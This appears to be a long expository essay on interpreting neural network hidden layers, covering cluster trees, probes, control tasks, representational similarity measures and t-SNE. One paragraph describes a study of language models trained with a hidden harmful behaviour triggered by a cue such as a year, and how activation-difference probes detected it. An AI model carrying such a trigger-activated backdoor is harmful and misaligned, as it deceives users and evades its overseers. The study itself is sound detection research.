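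Bullinaria first made a tree of 65 mean vectors, one for each of the main letter-to-sound correspondences. The vowels, consonants and silent letters formed separate groups, with a few anomalies, such as the k of "kit", which was grouped with the silent letters.

He then clustered 72 single words containing the letter i. The tree seemed to have one branch for the short i of "hit" and another for the long i of "hike". But "pint", which has a long i, was among "hint", "mint" and "tint", and "give", which has a short i, was next to "gibe". A whole family of long-i words, including "find" and "mind", was also on the short-i branch. The tree reflected the spelling rule that a final e lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions, which the network had also learned. Reducing the hidden layer to 30 units did not move the exceptions to the right branches.

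The averages could also mislead. In a tree of 68 words with *a* or *o*, the *a* words grouped around their mean vectors, but the mean vectors for *o* seemed closer to one another than to the words they averaged. This can happen when the words in a group are widely scattered. If they are typically 4.4 apart, each is about 3.1 from the group's average, so two averages that are 2 apart are closer to each other than to most of their own words.

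Bullinaria also found that the distances between the 65 mean vectors were all similar, averaging 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and concluded that clustering such points "doesn't make much sense anyway". Distances become more alike, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. For random points with activities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the distances is 48% of their average with two hidden units, but only 3% with 300. Bullinaria's figure is 15%, so his points had more structure than random ones, and the broad division into vowels, consonants and silent letters was probably not an accident. But further down the tree, very small differences in distance could decide which groups merged.

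### Distance and output

Bullinaria argues that the words were misplaced because an output unit responds to a weighted sum of the hidden activations, not to the distances between hidden patterns. A large change in the hidden layer has no effect on that unit if the sum stays the same, while a small change can switch the unit on or off.

Two hidden units are enough to show this. Suppose the output unit for long i has a weight of 20 from the first hidden unit, a weight of −20 from the second, and a threshold of zero. With invented activities for three words, the results are:

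| Word | Hidden activities | Total | Output for long i |
|---|---|---|---|
| pine | (0.9, 0.8) | 2 | 0.88 |
| pint | (0.2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| mint | (0.1, 0.2) | −2 | 0.12 |

"Pint" and "mint" are only 0.14 apart, so a clustering program merges them first, although they have different vowels. "Pine" and "pint", which have the same vowel, are 0.99 apart. The output unit's response depends only on the difference between the two hidden units' activities, but Euclidean distance also reflects their overall level, which varies much more here.

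The same problem was greater in Bullinaria's larger network, whose 76 output units could respond to at most 76 independent directions in the 300-dimensional space of hidden-unit activations. Variation along the other 224 or more directions had no effect on pronunciation but still counted towards every distance in the tree.

### Directions that separate random groups

Principal component analysis (PCA) did not solve the problem. The first two components separated the mean vectors of vowels, consonants and silent letters, but when Bullinaria plotted single words, many of the exceptions were still in the wrong place. The first three components together covered only 24% of the variance, or 38% in the network with 30 hidden units. PCA also ignores the output weights, so a direction with a lot of variation may have little to do with pronunciation.

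He also tried multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a flat map so that the order of the distances between them matches the original order as closely as possible. For the 65 mean vectors, the rank correlation between the map's distances and the original ones was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. On a map of single words, the exceptions tended to be at the edges of clusters, as near as possible to the regular words they resembled. But the map only showed the same distances more accurately, so "give" and "pint" still did not appear with the words that shared their vowels.

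Given words labelled as long i or short i, discriminant analysis finds the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups. Bullinaria scored each direction by the share of the variance along it that lay between the groups, with 1 as a perfect score. With 160 words, the direction scored 1.0000. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random, and the best direction for separating them also scored 1.0000.

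With so few words, this was bound to happen. On a plane, a straight line can divide any three points into any two groups, provided the points are not in a row. In the same way, 300 hidden units are enough to divide 301 points into any two groups. When Bullinaria used all 511 examples from the training set, the true groups scored 0.98 and the random ones 0.61. The random score is close to 300/510, or 0.59, the average expected from 300 measurements unrelated to the groups. The direction for the true groups also failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

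To get more data, Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words. The score fell to 0.83, and over 6,000 items were in the range where the two groups overlapped. He then adjusted the direction in small steps until every item was on the correct side, but the items nearest the boundary were not the ones with borderline network outputs. The same adjustment found a direction that separated the training examples into random groups.

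Random groups are nearly always separable when the number of points is less than about twice the number of dimensions. For 300 hidden units the limit is around 600 points, so a direction that separated 511 examples could still be meaningless. For the smaller network, with 30 units, the limit is around 60. Bullinaria's procedure could no longer separate random groups there, so a good separation was evidence about the network.

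### Using the network's own weights

In a network with one hidden layer and one output unit for each phoneme, the output weights already define the right direction, so nobody needs to search for it. For each word, Bullinaria calculated the total input to a phoneme's output unit, minus the threshold, before the logistic function. A positive result means the unit is more on than off.

He plotted each word's total for long i against its total for short i. Every word was now on the correct side, including "pint" and "give". In the large network, the direction from discriminant analysis was 113° from the one the network used, or 67° if opposite directions are treated as the same. The adjusted direction was 63° away. Both had separated the groups well despite these large angles. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angles were only 24° and 3°.

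The plot also showed which words were close to being mispronounced. The words nearest the boundary tended to be exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations such as "wind". If words near the boundary take longer to read aloud, uncommon exceptions should be the slowest, which broadly agreed with experiments on people. Bullinaria then simulated damage by shrinking all the weights. The points drifted in roughly the same direction, and the first to cross the boundary tended to be uncommon exceptions, which the network then pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

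These results also suggest that the tree was wrong only as a guide to pronunciation. The hidden patterns for "pint" and "mint" really were similar, and this similarity helps to explain why "pint" was vulnerable to damage. Projection on the output weights, by contrast, leaves out everything in the hidden layer that doesn't affect the chosen outputs. It is also much more complicated when several output units encode each answer together, as in the standard version of NETtalk.

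### Contribution analysis

Sanger had already proposed a more general way to take the output weights into account in 1989. Contribution analysis multiplies the activity of each hidden unit by its output weight before any other statistics. As Shultz and Elman (1994), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain, a large weight contributes little if the hidden unit is almost off, and a high activity contributes little if the weight is small. For input i, hidden unit j and output unit k, the contribution is

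c = w × a × s,

where w is the weight from j to k, a is the activity of j, and s is +1 if k should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the correct answer. Sanger calculated all the contributions in a small version of NETtalk and applied PCA to those for one output unit or one hidden unit at a time. This showed how the hidden units shared the work of producing an output, or which outputs a single hidden unit affected.

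Contribution analysis fixes only part of the problem with distances. It correctly removes a hidden unit whose output weight is zero. But in the example with "pine", "pint" and "mint", the two weights are equally large, and the contributions before multiplying by s are (18, −16), (4, −2) and (2, −4). "Pint" is still much closer to "mint" than to "pine", because the shared activity cancels out only when the output unit adds the contributions together. Including s doesn't change which two words are closest.

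Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks with connections that bypass the hidden layer. They used cascade-correlation, a training method that adds hidden units one at a time, each in its own layer. Every input and hidden unit connects directly to the output. Much of the computation can therefore happen outside any one hidden layer, and a cluster tree of hidden activity would show only part of it. Shultz and Elman put the contributions from all these units into one table and applied PCA to it.

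In one test, the network received two numbers between 0 and 1 and had to switch its output on if exactly one of them was large. The three trained networks had different weights and sometimes different numbers of hidden units, but the 100 inputs formed four clusters of 25, one for each combination of large and small. In a harder test, networks learned to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point was on. The analysis showed that they treated points on opposite sides of the centre alike, but it did not separate the two spirals.

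The choice of statistics was part of the problem. Shultz and Elman had applied PCA to the correlations between contributions. A unit's output weight is the same for every input, and multiplying a variable by a positive constant does not change its correlations, so this removed the size of the weights, which contribution analysis was supposed to add. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, used covariances instead, which keep the size of each contribution. They also left out s, because a network does not receive the correct answer while it is producing its own. With these changes, two components separated the spirals except for 22 of the 194 points. An analysis that includes the output weights can therefore still miss a distinction that the network makes.

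Removing a unit is a more direct way to find out what it does. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as how much the network's error increases when the unit is removed. In one of their tests, four inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the correct answer, so the first was enough by itself. The trained weights, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, reflected these correlations in the training data. But removing the inputs showed that the network needed only the first, which was the only one with a substantial relevance, at 5.36.

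### From random groups to control tasks

Bullinaria's test with random groups has a close modern counterpart in work on linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from activation vectors. Several research teams independently introduced probes in 2016, for networks that process language or images. Researchers test a probe on examples it was not trained on. This rules out the simplest kind of false success, because a direction that happens to separate random groups of training words will not predict random labels for new words.

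Because the same words recur in language data, a probe can also do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever that word occurred. For example, "walk" might always count as an adjective. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

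They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word in a sentence into vectors that depend on the surrounding words. On the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes look equally informative if you compare only their accuracy on the real labels. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered that accuracy by only 0.1 points.

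Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Source of the vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First layer of ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second layer of ELMo | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe predicted the real labels barely better from the second layer than from an untrained one, much as untrained recurrent networks can already have sensible clusters. But words were harder to memorise from the second layer than from any other, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical information there. Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

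The same table also shows a weakness of the measure. Every row uses the same type of probe, but accuracy on random labels varies by more than ten points, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that control-task accuracy dropped substantially for a model with random weights. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the vectors make words easy to identify, not that the probe is too powerful.

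Control tasks are still common. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) used them to check probes for five properties of words, and the probes did significantly worse on random labels for all five. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels for a three-way classification in 13 language models. Accuracy fell from 69–91% with the real labels to 33%, the level of guessing.

Shuffling labels in this way is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's, because no probe can do better than guessing when the test examples are new and the labels have no pattern. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) points out that comparisons that must score at chance only verify that the experiment works as intended, and that the informative baselines are those that could succeed. Its probes estimate whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. One baseline uses only brightness, contrast and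 motion, and scores between 0.58 and 0.66. The weakest model result in that comparison was 0.16 higher than its baseline.

Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcuts they worry about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have exploited a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control assigns random labels by position instead of by word. Not every task needs such a control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that its probes could not have succeeded by memorising words.

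Even a selective probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend following a probe with a causal test, such as removing the direction it found and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Bullinaria's directions show the need for such a test, since they separated the two vowels well but were more than 60° away from the one that determined the network's output. Barez and colleagues also note that unchanged behaviour after a removal doesn't prove that the information was unused, because the network may have another copy of it.

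### Why the trees lost favour

In 1994, Thornton described cluster analysis of hidden units as part of the connectionist researcher's "standard toolkit". Later histories of the field give it little space. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) reports that extracting rules from networks remained popular through the 1990s and early 2000s. The history in Barez and colleagues' survey covers Elman's use of PCA, the extraction of automata, and a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, but does not mention NETtalk's cluster tree.

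Bullinaria showed that cluster trees misplaced exceptions, and Thornton argued that the trees were mainly evidence about the training data. Mozer and Smolensky, who wanted to know what individual units do, mentioned cluster analysis as a step towards understanding networks, but complained that when you look inside a network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Shultz and Elman noted that it was unclear how to apply cluster analysis to networks with several hidden layers or with connections that bypass them, both of which current language models have.

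Others thought researchers had not said clearly enough what they were looking for. In 1990, Stephen Hanson, who had helped with the statistics for NETtalk, and David Burr published *What connectionist models learn*, a long article on learning and representation in networks, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In a commentary printed with it, *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes found Hanson and Burr's concept of representation vague and asked for a formal theory of it. The objection also applies to cluster trees. A tree shows that some hidden patterns are closer together than others, but without such a theory it is unclear how close they must be for the network to represent "vowel".

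Eight years later, after a decade of cluster trees, psychologists were still arguing about whether anyone could learn much from a trained network. Green had argued that the interactions between units are generally unfathomable and that a network therefore teaches us little, if anything, about the mental ability it models. In a reply, Goldsmith (1998) disagreed with both the premises and the conclusion.

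Whether any of these criticisms caused the decline is conjecture. Elman's trees and NETtalk's remained well known, and many researchers may have moved on to other methods or other kinds of network. The most plausible reason is that a probe produces a number, which researchers can compare across layers and models, test on new data and set against a control. Two people can look at the same dendrogram and disagree about which branches matter. The size of the trees was probably also a problem. Elman's tree of about 27,500 hidden states was already too large to print, and a modern language model can produce that many for each layer from a few dozen pages of text. Large collections of labelled text also made it easier to test for a chosen property than to name the groups that a clustering program had found.

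Parts of the method survived. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) wrote that some of Elman's techniques, including clustering words by their hidden states, were still relevant. The mean vector has lasted even better. Many researchers now average a model's activations over each of two sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction can serve as a probe.

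In a 2024 study described by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. They separately averaged the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the averages as a direction in activation space. None of these examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. In over 99% of comparisons between a prompt with the trigger and one without, the prompt with the trigger scored higher along this direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this was because the two kinds of prompt were already far apart in activation space.

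## Clusters as concepts, and the comparison of different networks

Philosophers drew a broader conclusion from cluster trees than most of the researchers who made them. From 1989, Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the regions into which training divides a network's activation space are the network's concepts. On this view, a network has the concept of a vowel if it has a region where the patterns for vowels fall. Two things are similar to a network if their activation vectors are close together. If Churchland was right, it should be possible to tell whether two networks, or two people, have the same concepts. Most of the later debate was about how to do this.

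### Regions as concepts

*Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (Prinz, 2012) describes Churchland's theory as holistic, prototype-based and neurally reductionist. It is holistic because the meaning of a region depends on where it lies among the other regions. It is prototype-based because the centre of a region corresponds to a typical example, such as an average vowel. It is neurally reductionist because it reduces concepts to patterns of activity in neurons. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists some facts the theory could explain: people largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster after a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

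Churchland's main examples included NETtalk and Gorman and Sejnowski's sonar network, which classified echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock. Its input for each echo was 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. The network trained on half of the 208 echoes, and the best version, with 12 hidden units, classified 90.4% of the other half correctly. Three trained human listeners, who heard 100 echoes each, scored between 88% and 97%.

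Churchland described training as dividing the space of hidden activations into two regions, with a typical metal echo near the middle of one and a typical rock echo near the middle of the other. The network classified a new echo by the region its activations fell in, and an ambiguous echo landed near the border.

The sonar network is weak support for the theory. A network that gives two different answers must put the corresponding hidden patterns on different sides of a boundary, but the patterns don't have to gather around two centres. The raw echoes were also fairly well grouped before any training. A program with no hidden layer, which gave each new echo the label of the most similar stored one, got 82.7% right.

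The philosopher Andy Clark was more interested in what cluster analysis could explain. In traditional cognitive science, researchers first work out what a task requires and then write a program that does it. Clark pointed out that connectionists instead train a network until it succeeds and then look for an explanation, and cluster analysis is one way to find it. A cluster tree is general enough to serve as an explanation because networks with different weights can share one, as the three NETtalk networks did. Clark also used missing clusters to explain failure. When Elman's network could not learn from the full range of sentences, its hidden-unit activations had not separated into useful groups.

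An explanation found after training depends on the analyst's choices and may not match what the network does, as Bullinaria's misplaced exceptions show. Clark's approach therefore works best when the tree leads to a testable prediction, such as which new inputs the network will get wrong.

### Different networks, different spaces

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, philosophers at Rutgers University, made the best-known objection to Churchland's theory in 1992. They argued that if two concepts are the same when they have the same position in a space, we must also define when two spaces are the same. A point in activation space has 80 coordinates in a network with 80 hidden units and 120 in a network with 120, and nothing makes a position in one space the same as a position in the other. Giving both networks 80 units doesn't solve the problem, because unit 7 may play unrelated roles in the two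 networks.

Matching the axes by what they mean requires deciding when two axes have the same meaning, which is the question the theory was supposed to answer. Fodor and Lepore thought this left Churchland with a form of holism in which each thought depends on all of a person's other thoughts. On this view, since no two people have exactly the same thoughts, no two people could share a concept, and communication would be impossible.

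Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, also in San Diego, accepted that a pattern's relations to other patterns determine what it represents, but denied that this makes networks impossible to compare. They considered comparing the cluster trees of two networks. This would do for judging by eye, but they knew of no accepted way to turn the similarity of two trees into a number. So they went back to the distances from which the trees are built:

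1. Give the same inputs to both networks and record their hidden activations.
2. Within each network, calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The comparison doesn't match individual units across the two networks, so the networks can have different numbers of units. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in one network leaves its distances unchanged, and multiplying all its distances by the same positive number leaves the correlation between the two networks' distances unchanged.

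Two invented networks, one with two hidden units and one with three, each receive the inputs red, orange and blue. The smaller network produces the hidden-unit activations (0.9, 0.1) for red, (0.8, 0.3) for orange and (0.1, 0.9) for blue. The larger one produces (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.3, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), in the same order. The last row of the table shows a network identical to the larger one except that its patterns for orange and blue are swapped.

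| | Red to orange | Red to blue | Orange to blue | Correlation with the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 0.224 | 1.131 | 0.922 | |
| Three units | 0.300 | 1.109 | 0.837 | 0.99 |
| Three units, orange and blue swapped | 1.109 | 0.300 | 0.837 | −0.88 |

The activation vectors of the first two networks look nothing alike, but both networks place orange close to red and far from blue. The swapped network has the same three points as the one above it but gets a strongly negative score, because the method depends on which input produces which point.

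### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with one output unit for each colour. The inputs were measurements of the light that each sample reflected at different wavelengths. In the first experiment, the researchers coded the inputs in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

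- the real code gave the light at 12 wavelengths as 12 numbers between 0 and 1;
- the binary code wrote each of those numbers as eight binary digits;
- the Gaussian code spread each number over five units;
- the sequential code ignored the light and gave only the sample's position in the list, as three digits.

They trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units. Correlations between networks with the same code but different starting weights were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes were all above 0.8, and their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

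The agreement between codes is partly explained by how similar three of them were before they reached any network. The distances between inputs in the real and Gaussian codes had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential code was really different, and even it carried a good deal of information about colour, because the samples were numbered in colour order, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on.

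The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. It used only the real code, now with all 61 wavelengths, and a version of the sequential code. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that had the same code agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.934 for each code. But the correlation between networks with the real code and networks with the sequential code was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because these networks had trained for less time.

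These results are convincing evidence that the number of hidden units made little difference, but much weaker evidence that networks with different senses arrive at the same concepts. The second experiment is the clearest test of the latter claim, and its networks learned the same five categories with quite different distances between the samples.

A high correlation between the distances in two networks may show only that both learned the same labels. Suppose there are five colours, and each network maps all samples of a colour to a single point, but the distances between colours in one network are unrelated to those in the other. About a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour, so their distance is zero in both networks. If the standard deviation of the distances between the five points is 20% of their average, the correlation between the networks will still be about 0.83. Testing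 for similarity beyond the labels requires correlating the distances between colours separately from those within each colour.

### The same geometry and the same meaning

Churchland welcomed the method as "a decisive answer" and revised the theory in 1998. A point's content now depended on its position relative to other points and on what in the environment caused it, rather than on the axes. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered a different question. They had been asking about a semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness or weight, while the axes of a neural space are neurons. A way to match states across brains with different numbers of neurons doesn't automatically match meanings.

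They gave the example of two people who both place rocks on scales of hardness, colour and weight. One also has a scale for how alive things are, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The two agree on every scale they share, but it seems wrong to say that they have the same concept of a rock. They also asked why, if causes in the environment determine what the axes mean, causes shouldn't determine what every concept means. The concept "dog" would then mean dog because dogs cause it, and its position in a space would be irrelevant.

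Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similar meanings are enough for a theory of meaning. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with the imitation. To explain what people do, a theory has to specify in what respect two concepts are similar, and the distance between them doesn't show that.

Fodor and Lepore mostly objected to fitting a smaller space inside a larger one by matching their axes, which Laakso and Cottrell's method does not do. But they were right that two systems can arrange the same things in the same way for different reasons, and later experiments on image networks confirmed this.

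Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argued instead that the clusters themselves carry the content. Trained networks often handle new inputs correctly, and a list of past activation vectors can't explain this, because a new input produces a vector the network has never had before. On Shea's account, if the new vector falls in an existing cluster, the network is doing the same thing with it as with the training examples in that cluster. It gets the right answer because the new input shares some relevant property with those examples, and the cluster represents that property. If an input without the property falls in the cluster, the cluster misrepresents it.

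On Shea's account, two networks of any size can share a concept if the same inputs cluster together in both. The clusters can be arranged differently in each network, so two networks could have the same concepts and still score low on Laakso and Cottrell's measure. The two imagined colour networks that agree only about labels would have the same five concepts on Shea's account, but not on Churchland's.

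Shea's account requires clusters that match what the network does. Bullinaria's network had no such clusters for exceptions such as "pint", and one of Blair and Pollack's networks had no obvious clusters at all. The account also faces the old problem of where to cut the cluster tree, since vowels, the sounds of the letter "a", and a single vowel sound can each form a cluster at a different height.

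In 2016, Azhar proposed using the output weights to set the boundaries, which avoids some of these problems. Townsend (2023) describes the proposal in detail. If an output unit receives 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 from two hidden units, the line where this total is zero divides the activation space in two. Each region represents the class of input with which it has the strongest statistical association. This method puts "pint" on the correct side, as Bullinaria's projections did. But the regions correspond to the outputs, so they cannot reveal an intermediate category that the network uses to produce them, such as vowels in NETtalk.

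Townsend also describes O'Brien and Opie's view that a hidden layer represents things in the way a map does, because the relations among its patterns resemble the relations among the things themselves. To compare these theories, Townsend trained networks to judge the hue, saturation or lightness of colours from the same measurements of reflected light. Networks with the same task developed similar arrangements of patterns even if their designs differed, and the arrangements matched independent descriptions of how colours are related. Townsend concluded that resemblance explains the networks better than clusters do, because the arrangement also contained information that the networks had not been trained to use. That is a good reason to study the whole arrangement, although it doesn't show that the extra information had any effect.

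### From colour networks to brains and large models

Laakso and Cottrell's method became much more widely used in neuroscience through representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008. RSA follows the same steps. The researcher makes a table of how different a system's responses to each pair of stimuli are, then compares the tables from two systems. Researchers often measure this difference as 1 − r, as Rosenberg did for NETtalk. A table can come from a network, recordings of neurons, brain scans or people's judgements of similarity, so RSA can compare a network with an animal.

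In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trace RSA to the debate between Churchland and his critics, and argue that many of Fodor and Lepore's objections apply to it. They tested this with networks that classified images into eight categories. In some training images, a single pixel revealed the category. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and could no longer classify images without it.

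The researchers then scored how well these networks matched recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. In one condition, they had chosen the pixels so that the relations among them mirrored the relations among the categories in the monkeys' cortex. These networks matched the cortex as well as networks trained normally on natural images did. The score was much lower when the pixels were arranged differently or missing. Monkeys do not recognise objects by a single pixel, so a good score can't show that two systems respond to the same features of an image.

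Machine-learning researchers mostly use a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues, including Hinton, proposed for comparing networks in 2019. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls its linear version the de facto standard in the field. Linear CKA subtracts a layer's average activation vector from every activation vector. For each pair of inputs, it then multiplies the activities of corresponding units and adds the products. This gives a table for each network, K and L, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

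CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums include every pair of inputs and each input paired with itself. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the colour example, the networks with two and three units score 0.996, and swapping orange and blue reduces this to 0.03.

CKA needs a baseline because it can be high for unrelated networks. If two layers of P units contain independent random numbers from a normal distribution, their CKA on N inputs will be about P / (P + N). With 80 hidden units and 79 inputs, as in the NETtalk tree, this is 0.50. With 10,000 inputs it is below 0.01. Random points in many dimensions are nearly equally far apart, and CKA counts this as a shared arrangement. A correlation between the two layers' distances avoids this problem because it measures only how the distances vary around their average.

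In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on one shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. This test compares only the closest relations, roughly the part of a cluster tree near the leaves. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest average overlap was only about 16%, compared with the 1% expected by chance among about 1,000 items.

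Recent criticism concerns what these scores mean. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed deep linear networks and showed that networks can do the same thing with different internal arrangements. For example, multiplying all the weights into one hidden unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves a linear network's outputs unchanged, but that unit now dominates every distance. Training that starts from small weights tends to avoid such solutions, which is why Saxe's earlier theory could predict the distances from the data. In general, though, two networks can behave the same way and still get a low score. The single-pixel networks also show that a high score doesn't mean two networks work in the same way.

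Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairs of inputs also misses the overall shape of a set of points, such as whether they form a ring, and they use topological methods to detect it. The Transmitter calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods", which leaves researchers free to choose the measure that gives the answer they hoped for.

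### Agreement and shared data

If two trained networks arrange their inputs similarly, the arrangement is probably not an accident of their starting weights. It could still come from the inputs, the labels or the way such networks learn, and a single similarity score doesn't separate these causes. Elman's tree had the same problem, since Chater and Conkey got the same groups from word counts, without a network.

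Of the possible reasons for agreement between networks, the inputs are the easiest to check. Two untrained networks with large hidden layers can agree closely just because each roughly preserves the distances between the inputs. Laakso and Cottrell ruled this out for their networks. In their second experiment, distances in the hidden layers had an average correlation of only 0.232 with those in the real code and 0.333 with those in the sequential code, compared with 0.934 between networks. Townsend's comparison of tasks also provides evidence against this explanation. The hue, saturation and lightness networks had identical inputs but developed different arrangements, so training had done more than compress the data.

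In other cases the inputs do seem to explain much of the agreement between networks. *Alignment and Refinement* used RSA on 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. In the first layer, both kinds formed colour categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which the study attributes to an efficient coding of the input statistics. Networks with a residual design, in which connections skip over layers, had systematically different categories, so design explains some of the disagreement.

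The convergence hypothesis treats shared data as part of the reason that models agree. Huh and colleagues argue that pictures and texts are both products of the same world, so models that learn either one well should end up with similar arrangements. But people also wrote the captions to describe the pictures, and large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Agreement could therefore reflect what people choose to photograph and write about, instead of how the world is organised. Training models on collections with no common sources, and with different habits of description, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

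An arrangement of activations may appear in every network without any of them using it, just as a probe may find information that a network doesn't use. Researchers can test whether the networks use it by changing the activations. If "orange" is close to "red" in two artificial networks and both use this arrangement, moving the activation vector for orange towards blue should change their answers in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) describe the same kind of causal test for brains, in which researchers change neural activity and observe the effect on behaviour.

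## Two-dimensional maps of deep networks

A similarity score compares two activation spaces with a single number, but researchers who study one deep network often want to see its activation space. A dendrogram of many thousands of points is unreadable. A scatter plot can show that many points, but a program must first reduce their hundreds of dimensions to two. PCA does this by keeping the directions of greatest variation. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, at the expense of accuracy in most other distances.

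### How t-SNE draws a map

The name t-SNE is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, developed it from an earlier method by Hinton and Sam Roweis. The program first turns distances into probabilities. For each point i, it calculates the chance of picking each other point j as a neighbour, if that chance falls with distance along a bell curve centred on i:

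p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where d is the Euclidean distance in activation space, σᵢ is the width of the curve, and the sum covers every point except i.

The analyst sets the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). If p(j|i) is equal for 30 points and zero for the rest, the perplexity is 30. The program searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity, so the curve is narrow where points are dense and wide where they are sparse. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50.

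In the earlier example with four letters, a is 0.224 from e, 0.894 from s and 0.990 from t. With a perplexity of 2, the width for a is 0.467, and the probabilities p(j|a) are 0.77 for e, 0.14 for s and 0.09 for t. The program combines the two probabilities for each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n points, so that the pᵢⱼ add up to 1.

It then places one map point for each input at random near the centre of the page and calculates probabilities from the distances m on the page, using a different curve:

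qᵢⱼ = (1 + mᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + mₖₗ²)⁻¹,

where the sum covers all pairs. This curve is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, and it falls much more slowly than a bell curve. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to solve what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can. The page has too little room for all the points at moderate distances, and with a bell curve their many weak attractions would squeeze the map into a ball.

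The slower curve makes room by stretching moderate distances. Suppose one pair of points has half the similarity of two identical points, and another pair has a hundredth of that similarity. If the widths are equal, the second pair is 2.6 times as far apart as the first in activation space. To match these similarities on the page, the second pair must be about ten times as far apart. Some of the white space between t-SNE clusters comes from this stretching.

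Finally, the program moves the map points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the q's match the p's:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

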